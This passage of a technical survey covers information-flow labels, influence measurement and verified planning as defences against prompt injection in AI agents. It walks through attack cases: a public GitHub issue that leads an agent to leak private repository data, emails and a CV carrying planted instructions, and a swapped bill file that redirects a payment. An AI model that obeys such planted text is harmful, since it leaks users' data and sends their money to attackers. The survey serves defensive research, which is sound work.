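Other researchers had already tried labels on agents. In f-secure (2024), Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao had an isolated planner write structured plans from trusted data, and untrusted components then carried out and refined those plans. They proved that untrusted data couldn't compromise their formal model, but Costa and colleagues say that the working system let implicit flows influence the plans. RTBAS (2025), which Zhong and colleagues developed at about the same time as FIDES, also tracks labels and checks them before tool calls. It estimates which parts of the context the model used and passes on only their labels, rather than the label of the whole context. The estimate comes either from the model's attention scores (the weights it gives to earlier tokens) or from asking another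 model. This keeps more data trusted, but a wrong estimate produces a wrong label.

### Planning with the labels in view

FIDES's planner isn't given the policies it has to satisfy, so it sometimes reveals a variable it didn't need, and its next call is then blocked. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES. Prudentia's tool descriptions include each tool's policy, and it tracks its own context label. Before revealing a variable, it must explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

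Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a trusted call. Reading the email would normally make the context untrusted, and the user would have to approve ten requests. If the user endorses the email, the agent can complete all ten items after that one approval. Kolluri and colleagues present this as a gain, and it is one when the email contains nothing malicious. But the same approval would also cover an eleventh item added by an attacker, so the user has to read the email more carefully than any single request.

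The paper's larger contribution is a way to measure what labels save. Products such as GitHub Copilot already ask for approval before consequential actions, so the fair comparison is with an agent that keeps interrupting its user. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that fail the policy and therefore need a person. The human-in-the-loop load adds these up over the runs that complete their task:

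load = Σ v(τᵢ), over successful runs τᵢ.

The second measure, TCR@k, is the share of all n tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions each:

TCR@k = (1/n) × (number of successful runs with v(τᵢ) ≤ k).

Earlier papers compared a protected agent that was allowed no approvals (k = 0) with an undefended one that, in effect, had unlimited approvals. The results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini are quite different when both agents have the same limit.

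| Agent | Interventions on completed tasks | Tasks completed with none (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3 |
| Plain, with labels | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1 |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1 |

With o4-mini, interruptions fell from 36.8 under FIDES to 19.2, but overall completion was also slightly lower (73.2% against 75.7%). Interruptions are counted only in successful runs, so an agent that fails at tasks needing many interruptions appears to need fewer than it does. Kolluri and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a user would soon stop an agent that was making no progress.

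Kolluri and colleagues also ran Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated GitLab and Reddit websites. Between 15% and 61% of attacks diverted the plain agent from its task, depending on the site and model. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the plain agent with every model. However, the users' only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post. These are ideal for a system that hides strangers' text, because neither requires the planner to read it. The security result on AgentDojo also depends on the researchers' assumption that a person would reject any harmful call, which fails if users approve requests without reading them.

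### A public issue and a private repository

Microsoft's June 2026 account, *Information-flow control*, describes how the company's researchers have added security labels to working tools. Its main example is a leak that other researchers had demonstrated about a year earlier in coding assistants connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. The assistants reached GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to call outside tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

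In Microsoft's version, a user named Alex can read a company's private repository, a store of code and documents. A stranger opens an issue, which is a bug report or request, in a public repository and asks for a comment containing information from the private one. Alex's agent handles the issue with Alex's permissions, so it can read the private files and post them publicly.

| Step | Context label afterwards |
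|---|---|
| Alex asks the agent to handle the issue | trusted, public |
| The agent reads the issue | untrusted, public |
| The agent reads the private repository | untrusted, private |
| The agent tries to post a public comment | the policy blocks the call |

The policy bars an agent from posting to a public channel once its context is both untrusted and private. An agent that works only on public repositories never has a private context, and one that works only on private repositories has no reason to post publicly, so both can finish without interruption. The policy blocks the last step of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, whether the issue contains an obvious command or a polite question.

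GitHub had already added a filter for leaks of this kind. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning its MCP server's calls to public repositories for secrets such as credentials, and blocking calls that contained them unless the user chose to proceed. This protects exposed passwords in any agent, with no labels to maintain. But the filter only catches text it recognises as a secret, so it would miss a paragraph about an unannounced product.

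Microsoft's other example has no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered emails in an inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco has written too, and is curious about the figures but not yet authorised to see them. Each email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients, so after the agent has read both, anything it writes has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

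Marco is not in the set, so the agent can't send him a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on the email, the result would have been

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco},

and the reply could go out. No injection filter would help here, since neither email contains an attack.

### How the tools carry labels, and their status

MCP messages have a field for additional information, and Microsoft puts the labels there. Tools that support labels return them with their results, and other software ignores them. For each tool, the server can also supply a policy that allows a call, refuses it or refers it to a person. A policy may look up facts first, as the policy for posting to a Teams channel does when it fetches the list of members and compares it with the people allowed to read the message. For servers without labels, Microsoft has released a gateway that adds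 them, but someone has to write a labelling function for each tool and write or choose a policy.

As described in May and June 2026, all of this was optional or experimental:

- **GitHub's MCP server** attaches labels to its results if the operator switches the feature on. It only supplies the labels, and enforcement happens elsewhere. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the public documentation of the labelling code, notes that the package is missing from the latest version of its module, which may only mean that GitHub has moved the code.
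- **GitHub Copilot CLI**, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, keeps a context label and enforces policies when the user sets an experimental flag. It covers selected tools from GitHub's server and no other MCP servers.
- **Microsoft Agent Framework**, a toolkit for building agents, has included FIDES as an experimental feature since an announcement by Microsoft (2026) on 20 May. The June documentation describes it as available only in Python, with a .NET version to follow.

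Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that EchoLeak attacked, is not among them. Agent Framework also offers a trial mode that tracks labels and records violations without blocking anything, so developers can see how often the rules would interfere with real work.

### When one item taints everything

In the email example, the set {Alex} excludes Priya as well as Marco, so once the agent has read both emails, it can't automatically thank Priya for her own figures, even if the reply mentions nothing from Marco's email. This problem is called over-labelling, or "taint explosion". The combining rule treats every part of the context as if it affected every word of the output, so one item's label spreads to everything after it. This is safe because it never underestimates an item's influence, but the usual overestimate is frustrating. MITRE's study found the same behaviour in the low-water mark policy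 in the 1970s.

Microsoft lists among Agent Framework's limitations that after an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. An agent that keeps its context between requests, the kind that *SPA* (2026) sets out to secure, could carry this untrusted status from one request into the next. Hiding data in variables delays the label change only until the planner has to read the text itself.

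In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed one remedy, which looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer's label can be less restrictive because it only has to cover the messages the model saw, although the choice of messages may still depend on the ones left out.

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure influence instead. GIF stands for geometric information flow. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF considers small random changes to the embeddings of one passage and estimates how far they would shift the model's probabilities for the next token. It does this through the model's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how fast each output changes with each input. Close to a given prompt, the model then behaves roughly like a noisy channel

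Y = AU + N,

where U is the random change to the passage, N is noise, and A describes how strongly the output responds. The information that passes through such a channel is

½ log det(Id + τAAᵀ),

where Id is the identity matrix and τ is the variance of each component of U. If the passage has no effect, A is zero and so is the information.

In the paper's example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted text, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria and 16 to everything else. A monitor could use these measurements to block the recommendation, while allowing outputs that untrusted text had barely affected. Across three benchmarks and six open-weight models, GIF missed very few harmful flows. Measurements on a small model also predicted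 flows in models up to 200 times larger, so the method might work on models whose weights are private.

A Lean proof supports the claim that GIF doesn't underestimate the flow, but only for small changes around one prompt and under assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves. An attacker can replace a whole paragraph. Strong influence can also be legitimate. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the account number in the bill should determine the payment. Štorek and colleagues get their best overall accuracy by passing the suspicious flows to a language model to judge. With this help, a small model matched or beat GPT-5.5 at less than an eightieth of the cost. But a model that reads the attacker's text again makes the final decision. *APPA* instead keeps the strict combining rule and changes the monitor around it.

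### Who assigns the labels

Every guarantee in these systems depends on correct labels. A label that is too strict leads to needless approval requests or a failed task. If a label is too lax, the policy engine lets a harmful action through, and everything the agent derives from the mislabelled data is mislabelled too.

Even simple cases can be hard to label, as GitHub data shows. Microsoft describes files and issues from private repositories as trusted. The documentation on pkg.go.dev also lists those files as trusted, because only collaborators can change them, but it lists the contents of issues as untrusted in every repository, because an attacker may control them. If an agent reads a malicious issue in a private repository, the rule from Microsoft's example blocks it from posting a public comment only if the issue is labeled untrusted. If the issue is labeled trusted, a policy with robust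 declassification would treat the disclosure as intended by the user.

Trusting private files also means trusting the people who can add to them. A collaborator can copy an outsider's text into a private repository, and the label then reflects who saved the text rather than who wrote it. The same code labels an empty search result public because it contains no repository data. But an agent can learn from an empty result that no private repository mentions a certain customer, which is information about those repositories.

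In Agent Framework, labelling is mostly the job of each tool's developer, who can label each item the tool returns or declare one integrity level for all its output. If the developer does neither, the output takes the combined label of the inputs, according to the documentation. A declared level overrides that combined label, so if a developer carelessly declares a summariser trusted, it would turn a stranger's email into a trusted summary, which Biba's rule forbids.

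The framework labels tool output untrusted and public if it has no other label. Microsoft describes this default as failing closed, meaning that a forgotten label leads to refusal rather than access. That is true for integrity but not for confidentiality, because public is the most permissive confidentiality label. In the documentation's example, an agent reads a file of passwords and tries to post it in a comment on a public issue, and the file's private label blocks the comment. If the developer had forgotten that label and the default applied, the confidentiality check would have allowed the comment.

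Automatic labels can be wrong. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely, in which case the label is stricter than it needs to be. They also suggest that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection classifier has passed it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The classifiers tested by Ma and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues would be a poor basis for that decision. If an attacker got one document past the classifier, the policy engine would treat it as trusted, even if the engine itself worked correctly.

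## LLMbda: a machine-checked proof about information flow

Even if every document enters a pipeline with the right label, the program that carries labels from one value to the next can lose one. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found faults of this kind in CaMeL, which plans before it reads any untrusted data. They then designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved that its labels account for every influence of one value on another, except influence on whether a program finishes. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, verified the proof.

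### The branch that did not run

The classical remedy for implicit flows is to give everything assigned inside a branch the label of the branch's condition. But a monitor that watches a running program sees only the branch the program takes. Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2009), use a short function to explain why this is not enough:

```
y = true
z = true
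if x then y = false
if y then z = false
return z
```

Suppose x is secret, and is true when a confidential report shows a loss.

| Step | No loss (x is false) | Loss (x is true) |
|---|---|---|
| Set y and z | both true, public | both true, public |
| `if x then y = false` | skipped, so y stays true and public | y becomes false and secret |
| `if y then z = false` | z becomes false and stays public | skipped, so z stays true and public |
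| `return z` | false, public | true, public |

In both runs, z ends up as a copy of x with a public label. The monitor correctly labelled every assignment that ran, but the program skipped the assignment to y when x was false. The unchanged value of y then reveals something about x, but y keeps its old label because no step ran that would have changed it. This fault appears only when the two runs are compared, which is why noninterference is a property of pairs of runs.

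Garby and colleagues show that when a program in CaMeL's interpreter branches on a secret, a variable that would have been updated on the other branch keeps its public label, even though its value now depends on the secret. Each such leak reveals at most one bit, but a program can repeat it any number of times. An outsider would struggle to exploit this deliberately, because CaMeL's planner writes the program from the user's request alone. Still, ordinary plans often branch on a file's contents, and a guarantee based on labels should hold for any plan.

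One known fix is the "no-sensitive-upgrade" rule, which stops the program when code under a secret condition tries to change something public. In the table, the run with x true would stop at the third line of the function and return nothing. The rule also stops some harmless programs. Austin and Flanagan give a function that changes y under a secret condition and then sets y back to true in every case. It always returns true, so it reveals nothing, but the rule stops it whenever the secret is true. They propose a third label for "partially leaked" data, which lets the program continue until it tries to use such data in a sensitive way, such as by branching on it. LLMbda uses the stricter no-sensitive-upgrade rule.

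### The retry loop

Models make mistakes when they write code, so when a program fails, CaMeL's harness returns an error message to the planner, which writes a new version. But the failure may depend on data the planner must not see. For example, a program might crash because an email contains other text where a date should be, and the sender of that email has then influenced the next program.

CaMeL doesn't track this influence, because the retry loop is ordinary code outside the interpreter that carries the labels. Every attempt starts with clean labels, even though the planner has read errors from earlier ones. CaMeL's developers recognised the problem and censor the error messages, but Garby and colleagues point out that this gives no formal guarantee. Even a message with all its details removed reveals that the last attempt failed.

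They also found that when a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into fixed text, the result counts as trusted. Faults like this are hard to find by reading code, especially since the only formal definition of CaMeL's tracking rules is the Python program that implements them.

### Conversations inside the language

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which programs consist of functions applied to arguments. It adds a current conversation with a model, which a program can extend, copy or erase. The main operations are these:

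| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| `send e` | Adds the value of e to the conversation |
| `recv` | Gets the model's reply, adds it to the conversation and runs it as code |
| `fork e` | Runs e in a temporary copy of the conversation, then discards the copy and keeps the value |
| `clear` | Empties the conversation |
| `l : e` | Adds the label l to the value of e |
| `l ? e` | Tests whether the value of e may flow to l |
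| `assert l e` | Stops the program unless the value of e may flow to l |
| `endorse l e` | Gives the value of e the integrity part of l |

Like the context in FIDES, the conversation has one label for its whole history, so once a stranger's email enters it, every later reply is untrusted. The rule against changing public things under a secret condition also applies to the conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a program tells the model that x is false. Then, only if a secret is true, it tells the model that x is true, and finally it asks for x. LLMbda stops the program before it sends the second message.

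`recv` reads a model's reply as an LLMbda expression, so the reply may be a number, a piece of text or a new program. The interpreter also keeps a label for the control flow, which records what has influenced the choice of the current step. It runs each reply under the label of the conversation that produced it. If a model has read an untrusted email, any code it then writes can therefore produce only untrusted results.

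With `fork` and `clear`, a programmer can write Willison's quarantined model in one line. In simplified notation:

```
quarantine(p) = fork (clear; send p; recv)
```

The fork protects the main conversation from whatever is in p. Clearing the copy keeps the quarantined model from seeing anything said earlier. When the fork ends, only the labeled answer remains, and the main conversation is as clean as before.

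This separation is a fixed part of CaMeL's design, but in LLMbda the programmer chooses whether to make it and can do so many times in one program. If the programmer forgets to isolate a conversation, the guarantee still holds, because the later replies become untrusted and any tool that requires trusted input rejects them.

Garby and colleagues demonstrate this with an example from the CaMeL paper, in which a user asks an agent to send a meeting reminder to the person who last emailed them. The first agent does everything in one conversation, and text planted in the email makes it send a cancellation instead. Its outgoing message has an untrusted label even when there is no attack, so a policy requiring a trusted subject and body would block the legitimate reminder as well. A second agent writes its plan first, with a fixed subject and body, and uses a quarantined conversation only to find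 the sender's address. Given the same planted text, it still sends the reminder.

### The theorem

The theorem applies to any observer, with a label m marking the most that observer may see. If two starting points differ only in data hidden from the observer, the observer can't distinguish the visible results, except through the chance that the program never finishes. For secrecy, the observer sees only public data. For integrity, the observer sees only trusted data, so untrusted text can't influence anything that keeps a trusted label.

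Let C be a conversation and e a program. Write ∼ₘ for "equal apart from what is hidden at m", and ⟦C, e⟧ₘ for the probabilities of the results as the observer sees them. Leaving out the control-flow label, which is the same on both sides, the theorem is

if C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁, then ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧ₘ.

The symbol ⌣ means "compatible". Two sets of probabilities μ and ν are compatible if there is a third set ω, with a total of at most 1, such that

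μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every result q.

The full name of the property is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

The theorem is *probabilistic* because a language model samples its replies, so the same program can give different results each time it runs. A secret might change how often an agent recommends a supplier without any single recommendation revealing it. The theorem therefore compares the probabilities of results rather than single results. The February 2026 version of the paper, like FIDES, treated the language model as deterministic, but the July version removed that assumption.

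The guarantee is *termination-insensitive*, meaning that it tolerates differences in whether a program finishes. This was surprisingly hard to combine with probability. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish, but this gave the wrong definition. To see why, suppose a program asks the model for a fair coin flip, runs forever if the coin is heads and a secret is true, and otherwise returns the coin.

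| Secret | Returns heads | Returns tails | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| true | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Among the runs that finish, tails has a probability of 0.5 in one case and 1 in the other, so the discarded definition would reject the program for leaking through its output, even though the secret only prevented some runs from finishing. The two rows are compatible because the first row's probabilities for heads and tails are at least as large as the second's.

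The definition also limits how much the visible results can differ. If div is the probability of never finishing, then

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (div(μ) + div(ν)).

In the coin example both sides equal 0.25. If a program always finishes, the right side is zero and the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

In the formal model, "never finishes" includes programs that stop at a failed `assert` or at the rule against sensitive upgrades, as well as those that loop forever, because none of them produces a result. In practice, a user or an attacker may well notice such a stop, for example when a payment does not go through. *Trident* counts these refusals against a budget, whereas LLMbda's theorem does not cover them.

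Researchers have long accepted this gap because closing it would rule out many useful programs, including any loop whose length depends on a secret. If an observer sees only one final result, the gap leaks at most one extra bit. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues argue in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008) that programs that produce output as they run can leak more. A program could print 1, 2, 3 and so on, then hang when it reaches a secret number, so that the last line printed is the secret. This is slow for a long password but quick for a four-digit PIN. LLMbda's theorem compares final results, so it provides little assurance about an agent that sends emails and payments one by one before the program ends.

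The theorem covers every program without `endorse`, including programs that ask a model for code and run it. It assumes nothing about what that code contains or how the interpreter parses it. Earlier proofs about agents covered only a fixed architecture or a fixed loop. FIDES also guarantees only explicit secrecy, which is a weaker property.

The proof uses a second, imaginary way of running a program. As soon as a computation depends on data hidden from the observer, this version skips it and returns an empty value. It never uses hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities ω for both starting points. Skipping a computation also avoids any chance of getting stuck in it, so each visible result is at least as likely as in the real program. If μ₀ and μ₁ are the real probabilities, then

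μ₀ ≤ ω and μ₁ ≤ ω,

which is what compatibility requires.

### Endorsement

For tasks such as paying the bill in a file, LLMbda includes `endorse`. It replaces the integrity label of a value but leaves its confidentiality label alone:

integrity(result) = integrity(target) ⊔ integrity(control flow)

confidentiality(result) = confidentiality(value) ⊔ confidentiality(control flow)

Endorsing a secret password makes it trusted but keeps it secret. Garby and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds for any observer who ignores integrity, so secrets stay out of public results even if attackers choose all the untrusted text and the program endorses all of it. They call this variant "insulated" because weakening one kind of label can't weaken the other. It doesn't protect integrity.

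If a model reads an attacker's text and writes code containing `endorse`, the control-flow term makes those endorsements ineffective because the code runs under an untrusted label. They would work, however, if the program had endorsed the attacker's text before the model turned it into code. The paper suggests marking every endorsed value and refusing to endorse it again.

The paper also suggests endorsing only values from a fixed list. If a quarantined model sorts an email into one of eight categories, endorsing the category gives the sender at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence. A fixed list doesn't work for an account number, which could be almost anything. Neither restriction has a formal proof of its own yet.

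### What checking in Lean adds

A person could easily make a mistake in a proof of this size, since the imaginary way of running programs alone has 76 rules. Lean requires every step to be explicit and checks it with a small program called the kernel. A 2026 university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, puts the kernel at a couple of thousand lines and explains that only the kernel has to be right, even if the person or model that wrote the proof is unreliable.

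The kernel can't check whether a theorem expresses the intended idea. According to the lecture, even a well-formed statement can fail to do so. A reader of the LLMbda proof can skip the thousands of lines of argument but must still check the definitions, such as what it means for two starting points to look the same.

Machine-checked proofs about agents, such as Dongol's, usually cover a model of the system rather than the program that runs, which someone else writes. That program can contain a mistake that the model doesn't, as CaMeL's interpreter does.

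Garby and colleagues wrote their interpreter in Lean and proved that it behaves as the theorem assumes. They treat the language model as an answer book with a reply for every possible conversation at every point where the program might ask. If someone filled in the book by drawing replies at random with the model's own probabilities, the interpreter's results would have exactly the probabilities in the main theorem. In a live run, the interpreter contacts a real model instead.

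The agent's loop is written in LLMbda, so the verified interpreter serves as the harness. It runs the retries, keeps the conversations separate, and performs every label check. The theorem therefore covers the retry loop, which CaMeL left uncovered.

The proof does not cover the network call that fetches the model's replies or Lean's compiler, which turns the interpreter into a running program. It also assumes that each reply is a fresh sample that depends only on the conversation the interpreter sends.

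### Results on the banking tasks

To test whether such a strict language is usable, Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori. Its planner first writes a program and practises on invented data, where reading a file returns a fixed placeholder and payments do nothing. Since all this data is trusted, the planner can fail and retry without making its conversation untrusted. It then writes a final version to run on the real account. The practice runs don't reveal label errors, so a program can pass them all and then stop at a policy check in the real run.

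The experiment used AgentDojo's banking setting, which has 16 user tasks and nine attacks. Three models ran each of the 144 task-attack pairs three times, giving 1,296 attacked runs, and two of the attacks succeeded. The table compares Randori with CaMeL, which Garby and colleagues ran on two of the models with its policies on and off. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs didn't finish, so its totals are smaller.

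| Agent | Model | Utility, no attack (%) | Utility under attack (%) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0 | 63.4 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6 | 59.5 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5 | 60.2 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2 | 56.2 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7 | 71.1 | 1 of 240 |
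| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5 | 30.0 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5 | 41.5 | 0 of 357 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies cut its utility almost in half. Randori's checks are always on, yet without attacks it did about as well as CaMeL with its policies off. Garby and colleagues conclude that they get near-perfect security with almost no loss of utility, but the comparison is less clear than that. With only 16 tasks, the 95% margins of error on the figures without attacks are about 19 to 27 points either way. Under attack, Randori was nearly 13 points behind CaMeL with its policies off on MiMo-v2.5.

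Randori also enforces looser policies than CaMeL, which the paper describes as a deliberate simplification. Endorsement explains only part of Randori's lead in utility. On MiMo-v2.5, removing endorsement lowered Randori's utility by about 10 points, but the gap between Randori and CaMeL with its policies on was 27 points. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the looser policies and other differences between the agents.

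The security figures are also a weak test of the label checks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain. Planning first generally defeats such attacks without any labels, which is why CaMeL stopped all but 5 of 622 attacks with its policies turned off.

Two of those five exceptions were attacks that planning first should have stopped. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool. Although the plan was fixed in advance, whoever wrote the file could choose which tools ran. Labels would have caught this because each choice depended on untrusted text.

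Both successful attacks on Randori involved a single pair of tasks on GPT-5.2. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The plan endorsed the file's contents, and the agent paid. The labels worked correctly throughout. Without endorsement, the policy would have blocked both this payment and the legitimate one. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same type, and CaMeL's developers had placed it outside their threat model.

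In Randori, a planner model decides what to endorse, whereas the other systems ask the user. The planner decides before reading any untrusted data, so planted text can't influence what it endorses. Garby and colleagues argue that a user who asks the agent to pay the bill in a file has already authorised it to trust that file. That is reasonable for the payment the user had in mind, but the user hasn't seen the account number. The language also doesn't prevent the planner from endorsing far more than the task needs.

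### Labels, policies and tools

The theorem takes as given the labels that tools attach to their data. In the paper's list of banking tools, only file contents are labeled untrusted. But a stranger who sends someone money can usually write a message in the payment's subject line. If the tool that lists transactions returns that message as trusted, LLMbda will carry the wrong label through the rest of the program.

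A policy can also be wrong. In the meeting example, the email tool requires a trusted subject and body but accepts any recipient. The banking policies require a trusted recipient for an immediate payment, but the paper lists only a trusted amount for a new scheduled payment. As written, that rule would let an agent schedule a payment to an account number from a stranger's file without violating the theorem. Type-checking can reveal some errors before a plan runs, but it also depends on having the right rules.

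*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies Lean to the policies themselves. A developer writes the rules in Lean and can then prove that together they enforce a broader requirement, such as no network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. This could expose a missing rule like the one for scheduled payments, if someone thinks to state the requirement.

LLMbda's tools are simpler than real ones. Each is a function that takes a record of the account and returns an updated record, and all the data is inside the program from the start. Real tools exchange data with other systems while the agent runs, and a web server can record when each request arrives. Garby and colleagues list more realistic tools as future work. *Tether* monitors the effects of an agent's commands, because a script the agent runs may open a network connection that no policy on the command covers.

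Another assumption is that the model has no memory of earlier conversations. If a provider added such memory, `clear` would empty the conversation in the program but not the model's memory, and text from one conversation could reappear in another without a label. *PerMIT* (2026) deals with agents that have persistent memory and includes Lean proofs about integrity for the single-user part of its design.

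## Checking an agent's plan before it runs

LLMbda's interpreter checks labels while a program runs, so a failed check can stop an agent after some of its tool calls have taken effect. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a cheaper one. If the interpreter allows the cancellation but then blocks the payment for the new ticket, the user has no flight. With static verification, the agent submits a whole program, and the harness makes the first tool call only after a checker has verified that every possible run obeys the policy.

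A monitor judges a single run, call by call. A static checker has to establish that

t satisfies the policy, for every run t of the plan,

without knowing what the files, emails and web pages will contain. It usually does this by simplifying. CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, ignores the conditions on branches and loops and assumes that the program could take any path. The checker therefore considers every order in which the tools might run, but it may reject a safe plan because of a path the program would never take.

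Checking whole runs also covers rules that CaMeL's single-call policies can't naturally express, such as a requirement to close every incident ticket eventually. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans for a security team's assistant, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven before they ran, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected because the researchers designed the test around such rules.

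### Meijer's email assistant

*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025), an article in ACM Queue, proposes static verification as a general design for agents. Meijer compares it to how Java and .NET check compiled code for memory safety before running it, without trusting whoever wrote the code.

The article's main example is an assistant that can fetch and send email. A user named Michelle asks for a summary of her inbox, where one message contains planted instructions. An ordinary agent obeys them, sends the summary to an outsider, and leaves the message out of what it shows Michelle. In Meijer's design, the model writes a plan before anyone fetches the mail. In simplified form:

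```
emails  = fetch_mail()
summary = summarize(emails)
return summary
```

Here `emails` and `summary` are symbols, names for values that don't exist yet. As with CaMeL's generated programs, the planted message can't add a step.

The plan itself may still be harmful. The model reads the tools' descriptions before planning, and an attacker may have written one of them. A user may also ask for something the company forbids. In either case the plan could contain an extra line:

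```
send_email(to=outsider, body=summary)
```

Meijer's policy for this case forbids data from the inbox from reaching the body of an outgoing email if the recipient is outside the company's domain. A tool such as CodeQL, which searches programs for paths that data can take, traces `emails` into `summary` and `summary` into the email's body. The recipient is outside the domain, so the harness rejects the plan before fetching any mail.

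### Contracts and the missing condition

Checking rules about what tools do, rather than where data goes, requires a contract for each tool. The contract consists of a precondition, which must be true before the call, and a postcondition, which will be true afterwards. A solver, a program that tests whether one logical statement follows from others, then uses the contracts to try to prove that the plan's steps produce the required result.

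Meijer illustrates this with a request to delete two files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The model finds a shorter plan, which is to delete everything matching `*.txt`. The first version of the specification has two parts:

- **Tool:** after the call, no file that matches the pattern exists.
- **Task:** at the end, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` do not exist.

The short plan satisfies both, even though it also deletes every other text file. Meijer's remedy is to add a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same, to the tool's postcondition. The condition is that files that don't match the pattern are unaffected, and Meijer concludes that the `*.txt` plan now fails.

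As printed, the plan would still pass, because the task's postcondition still mentions only two files. The task needs a frame condition too:

for every file f except `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, f exists afterwards if and only if it existed before.

If the folder also contains `notes.txt`, the solver can now reject the short plan. The tool's frame condition guarantees that each call leaves the other files alone, which lets the solver accept a plan that deletes the two files by name. Meijer presented the first specification as a warning about how easily people leave something out, and the corrected one also leaves something out.

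### A plan checked on every path

Meijer reports no experiments. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a similar design on airline and retail customer service and on work with files and documents. The planner writes a graph of steps joined by tool calls, with conditions that decide which branch to take. Dafny, a program verifier, then checks that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy.

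To do this, the verifier keeps a formula Σ for everything it knows at each step. If the plan calls a tool with precondition P and postcondition Q under a condition g, the verifier must prove

Σ(now) ∧ g ⇒ P,

and it then carries forward

Σ(next) = Σ(now) ∧ g ∧ Q.

Where several paths lead to the same step, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". It also keeps an imaginary log of calls to check rules about their order.

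One airline rule requires an agent to confirm that no flight on a reservation has been flown before cancelling it. Suppose a plan looks up the reservation, checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours and then cancels. Dafny finds a path to the cancellation with no check for flown flights, and Soteria sends the violated rule to the planner so that it can repair the plan.

Across 207 tasks and four models, no run with Soteria broke a specification. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best competing methods. The file and document tasks were much harder, and Soteria completed at most 18.6% of them with any model. These tests measured compliance with rules rather than resistance to planted text.

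Soteria's perfect record came mainly from checking each call at run time rather than from the static check. The run-time check is needed because a second model carries out the plan and may depart from it. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, He and colleagues found that verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10, while adding the run-time monitor reduced them to zero. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the plan's own next steps, but the main tests let the executing model choose its tools, so a proof about the plan offered little protection by itself.

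### Programs in a typed language

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a programming language's type system to check an agent's plan. A type describes a value, such as an integer or a date. In Haskell, the language the paper uses, types also specify which effects a piece of code may have, such as reading files or using the network. The paper's system, Elba, prompts a model to write a program of a particular type. If the program has the wrong type, the model gets the error message and tries again, and nothing runs until the program passes the type check.

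Their first example is an agent that compiles bibliographies, which may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer supplies three functions:

| Function | What it does | What its type enforces |
|---|---|---|
| `dblpSearch` | finds papers | returns only identifiers |
| `dblpFetchBib` | fetches an entry | returns a `Trusted Bib` |
| `appendToBibFile` | writes an entry to the file | accepts only a `Trusted Bib` |

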